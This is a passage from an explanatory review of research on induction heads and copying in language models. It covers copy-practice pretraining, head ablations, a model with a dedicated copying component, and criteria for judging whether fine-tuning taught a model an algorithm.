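Sabry and Belz did the reverse by giving models extra practice at copying. Their method, Bi-Induct, inserts the short random copying examples described earlier into ordinary text. At the start of training, half of the natural texts had one of these examples before them, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Models with the same number of parameters had the same training compute.

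In the 130-million-parameter model, the extra practice produced induction heads about three layers earlier in the network and gave five heads a positive induction score instead of three. In the 500-million-parameter model, induction heads appeared about two layers earlier, and eight heads had a positive score instead of seven. The result reversed at a billion parameters, where the model trained only on natural text had higher early peaks and 12 such heads, compared with 6 for the best Bi-Induct version. The paper concludes that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity, but its measurements support this only for the two smaller sizes.

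Task performance hardly changed. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best Bi-Induct versions scored 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3, from the smallest model size to the largest, while the models trained on natural text scored 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item, the methods performed similarly at the two smaller sizes, but training on natural text was clearly better at a billion parameters.

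Sabry and Belz then removed the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer (at least one per layer) and compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table compares the model trained on natural text with the version given practice in forward copying. The last two columns give the change in score on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Training | Perplexity | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
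|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | Natural text | 21.8 | −22.6% | +17.0% |
| 0.13B | With forward copying | 25.8 | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | Natural text | 16.0 | −14.6% | −4.2% |
| 0.5B | With forward copying | 17.9 | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | Natural text | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| 1B | With forward copying | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |

They conclude that models trained on natural text depend more on their induction heads, while the extra practice creates redundant ones. The evidence is mixed. At 0.5 billion parameters, removing induction heads lowers the natural-text model's score by 10.4 points more than removing random heads does, but the difference is 14.1 points for the model given extra practice. In the smallest model, removing random heads improved the score by 17%, so the measurement is also very noisy.

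The better-supported result is that, at the two smaller sizes, stronger signs of induction brought no clear benefit on other tasks. This doesn't prove that copying practice is useless, because the copying examples replaced natural text, and the higher perplexity shows that losing that text hurt the models. A fairer test would replace the same amount of natural text with random tokens that never repeat, which would remove the same text without giving any practice in copying.

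### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

Olsson and colleagues first linked induction heads to wider abilities. They measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's predictions between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Many researchers use the same term for few-shot learning, in which a model infers a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) showed that these two abilities depend on different heads.

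They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task the examples illustrate. To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming a country's capital. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so the prompt no longer illustrated the task, and inserted the head's average output. A head scores highly if this makes the correct answer more probable.

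The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But heads that scored highly on one measure tended to score well above average on the other, so removing induction heads could also remove part of the function-vector mechanism. They therefore repeated the ablation and left the top function-vector heads in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then harmed few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads harmed it substantially, even when the top induction heads stayed in place.

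In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads for the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th token, though the difference shrank as models got larger. This fits the HAPAX results, in which that improvement disappeared while performance on the abstractive tasks held up. Much of the improvement apparently comes from predicting phrases that have already occurred in the text.

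Induction heads might still help during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, while function-vector heads appeared after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. But function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and its few-shot learning depended on them. They can therefore form without a strong copying phase, although a weak one may be enough, since HAPAX left some prefix matching in place.

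### Models with a dedicated copying component

The best evidence that copying helps elsewhere comes from *Copy-Paste Language Models*, published in October 2026. These models have a second output component that points at earlier positions in the text and proposes the tokens found there. The final probability of a token *v* is a mixture,

$$p(v) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

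where $p_{\text{LM}}$ comes from the ordinary output layer and $p_{\text{copy}}$ from the copying component. The model sets the weight λ afresh for every token, and it learns when to copy without any examples labelled for this purpose.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without the copying component on the same 200 billion tokens, then fine-tuned both to follow instructions. The average covers two mathematics tests (MATH and GSM8K), two programming tests and one instruction-following test. Each entry gives the score without the component, then with it.

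| What the layers can attend to | Average | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole text | 24.2 → 26.4 | 13.9 → 17.5 | 28.9 → 33.1 |
| The whole text in some layers, 256 tokens in the others | 24.3 → 25.5 | 16.5 → 17.4 | 27.9 → 30.4 |
| The last 256 tokens | 18.9 → 24.0 | 7.2 → 16.4 | 18.6 → 25.2 |

The average gain is 1.2 to 5.1 points overall and 1.7 to 7.9 points across the two mathematics tests. Copying could plausibly produce these gains, since a written solution reuses numbers from the question and from earlier lines. However, the tests are easy, since MATH here includes only the two lowest difficulty levels and the mathematics scores estimate how often at least one of four attempts is correct.

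At least two other features of the design could explain some of the gain. One is that the copying component sees the whole text, even in the model whose layers see only the last 256 tokens. That model improved the most, perhaps partly because it regained access to the distant text. This can't explain the gain of the first model, whose layers already see the whole text.

The second explanation is that the component makes training more effective in general. An ordinary output layer turns a vector of at most a few thousand numbers into scores for 49,152 tokens. During training, the error signal passes back through this same narrow layer, which in the smallest models removes more than 99% of the signal's size. The copying component gives the signal a second, much wider route into the rest of the network.

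The researchers tested this in models with 135 million parameters. When they blocked the second route but kept the component, only about a quarter of the improvement in loss remained. The component brought no gain in models trained on single bytes, where the vocabulary has only 257 entries and the output layer is no longer a bottleneck. The larger models with the component also predicted tokens better when they gave copying almost no weight, which again suggests a general benefit.

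But blocking the route also prevents the network from learning internal vectors that make copying easier, and the blocked model did copy much less. The result therefore doesn't show whether the benefit came from a better training signal or better support for copying. The byte experiment is more convincing on this point, but both experiments measured the loss of small models rather than the mathematics scores of large ones. A direct test would switch off the copying component in the fine-tuned model while it solves the problems. If accuracy hardly changed, the component would have helped mainly during training.

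### Models that prove theorems and miscopy strings

Language models proved research-level theorems in 2026, and computers checked some of these proofs line by line. That year, Wen et al. and Guo et al. found that leading models often miscopied repetitive strings. We therefore can't infer from miscopying that a model can't reason, or from a proof that it can copy 1,000 letters reliably.

The two tasks allow for errors differently. Suppose an attempt at a proof succeeds 1% of the time and a program can recognise a correct proof. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

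$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99\%$$

The model gets only one attempt at each copy, and even with 99.9% accuracy per letter, it reproduces 1,000 letters without error only about 37% of the time. Proofs consist of varied text, which is easier to copy by matching local context than a long run of one letter.

The comparison also involves different systems under different conditions. In their test with repeated blocks, Wen and colleagues set Gemini 3.1 Pro to low reasoning and turned reasoning off in Qwen3.6 Plus. Work on hard theorems usually involves long reasoning, many attempts and a proof checker. Running the same model on both tasks with the same settings would show how much of the contrast comes from the model.

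A model that can run code may not need to copy unaided. If the string is in a file, the model can write a one-line program that prints the file's contents exactly, at any length. With tools, the task tests whether the model chooses a suitable method. This doesn't help if the model has to type the string into the program, because that is the same copying task. An evaluation should therefore state whether the model had tools and whether they could access the source directly. A perfect score with tools describes the whole system and is not evidence of a copying circuit in the model.

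### A worked judgement

The claim "fine-tuning taught this model an algorithm" combines two claims, that the model now follows a general procedure and that it learned this procedure from fine-tuning. The first three rows of the table concern the procedure, the next two concern its origin, and the last concerns any mechanism proposed to explain it.

| Test | Supports the claim | Weakens it | Refutes it |
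|---|---|---|---|
| New inputs of familiar length | Equally accurate on random, repetitive and unbalanced strings | More errors on some kinds of string | Consistent failure on one kind that the procedure should handle |
| Longer inputs | The error rate per token stays about the same | The error rate rises gradually | The output follows a rule tied to the training length, such as a fixed distance back |
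| New combinations | The model combines the procedure with another one it learned separately | It does so only after a worked example | It fails at every combination, if the claim includes combining steps |
| The model before fine-tuning | Many different prompts fail | Some prompts succeed some of the time | A prompt alone gives the same accuracy on the same tests |
| Amount of fine-tuning needed | About as much as for a rule that pretraining can't have supplied | Far less than for such a rule | A few short examples that only show the format are enough |
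| Removing the proposed circuit | The task fails, and removing random parts does little | Removing random parts does similar damage | The task survives removal of the whole circuit, which refutes the proposed mechanism but not the procedure |

Exact-copy accuracy falls with length even when the error rate per token is constant, so on longer inputs the pattern of errors is more informative than their number. Random errors should occur anywhere, while a model that matches too little context makes errors mainly after ambiguous tokens.

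The fine-tuned GPT-2 only partly meets these criteria for backward copying. It copied sources without repeated tokens perfectly at up to twice the training length, which is evidence that it uses a general procedure for such sources. Its accuracy fell on longer sources with repeats, so the claim that fine-tuning taught it "an algorithm" fails if that means one that copies any string. "Taught" is also less apt because pretrained models already depended on the anti-induction circuit when copying backward, and nobody has measured how little fine-tuning would have been enough. The evidence supports the narrower claim that, after fine-tuning, GPT-2 reliably copies sources of unique tokens backward at the lengths tested, probably with a mechanism it already had in a weaker form.
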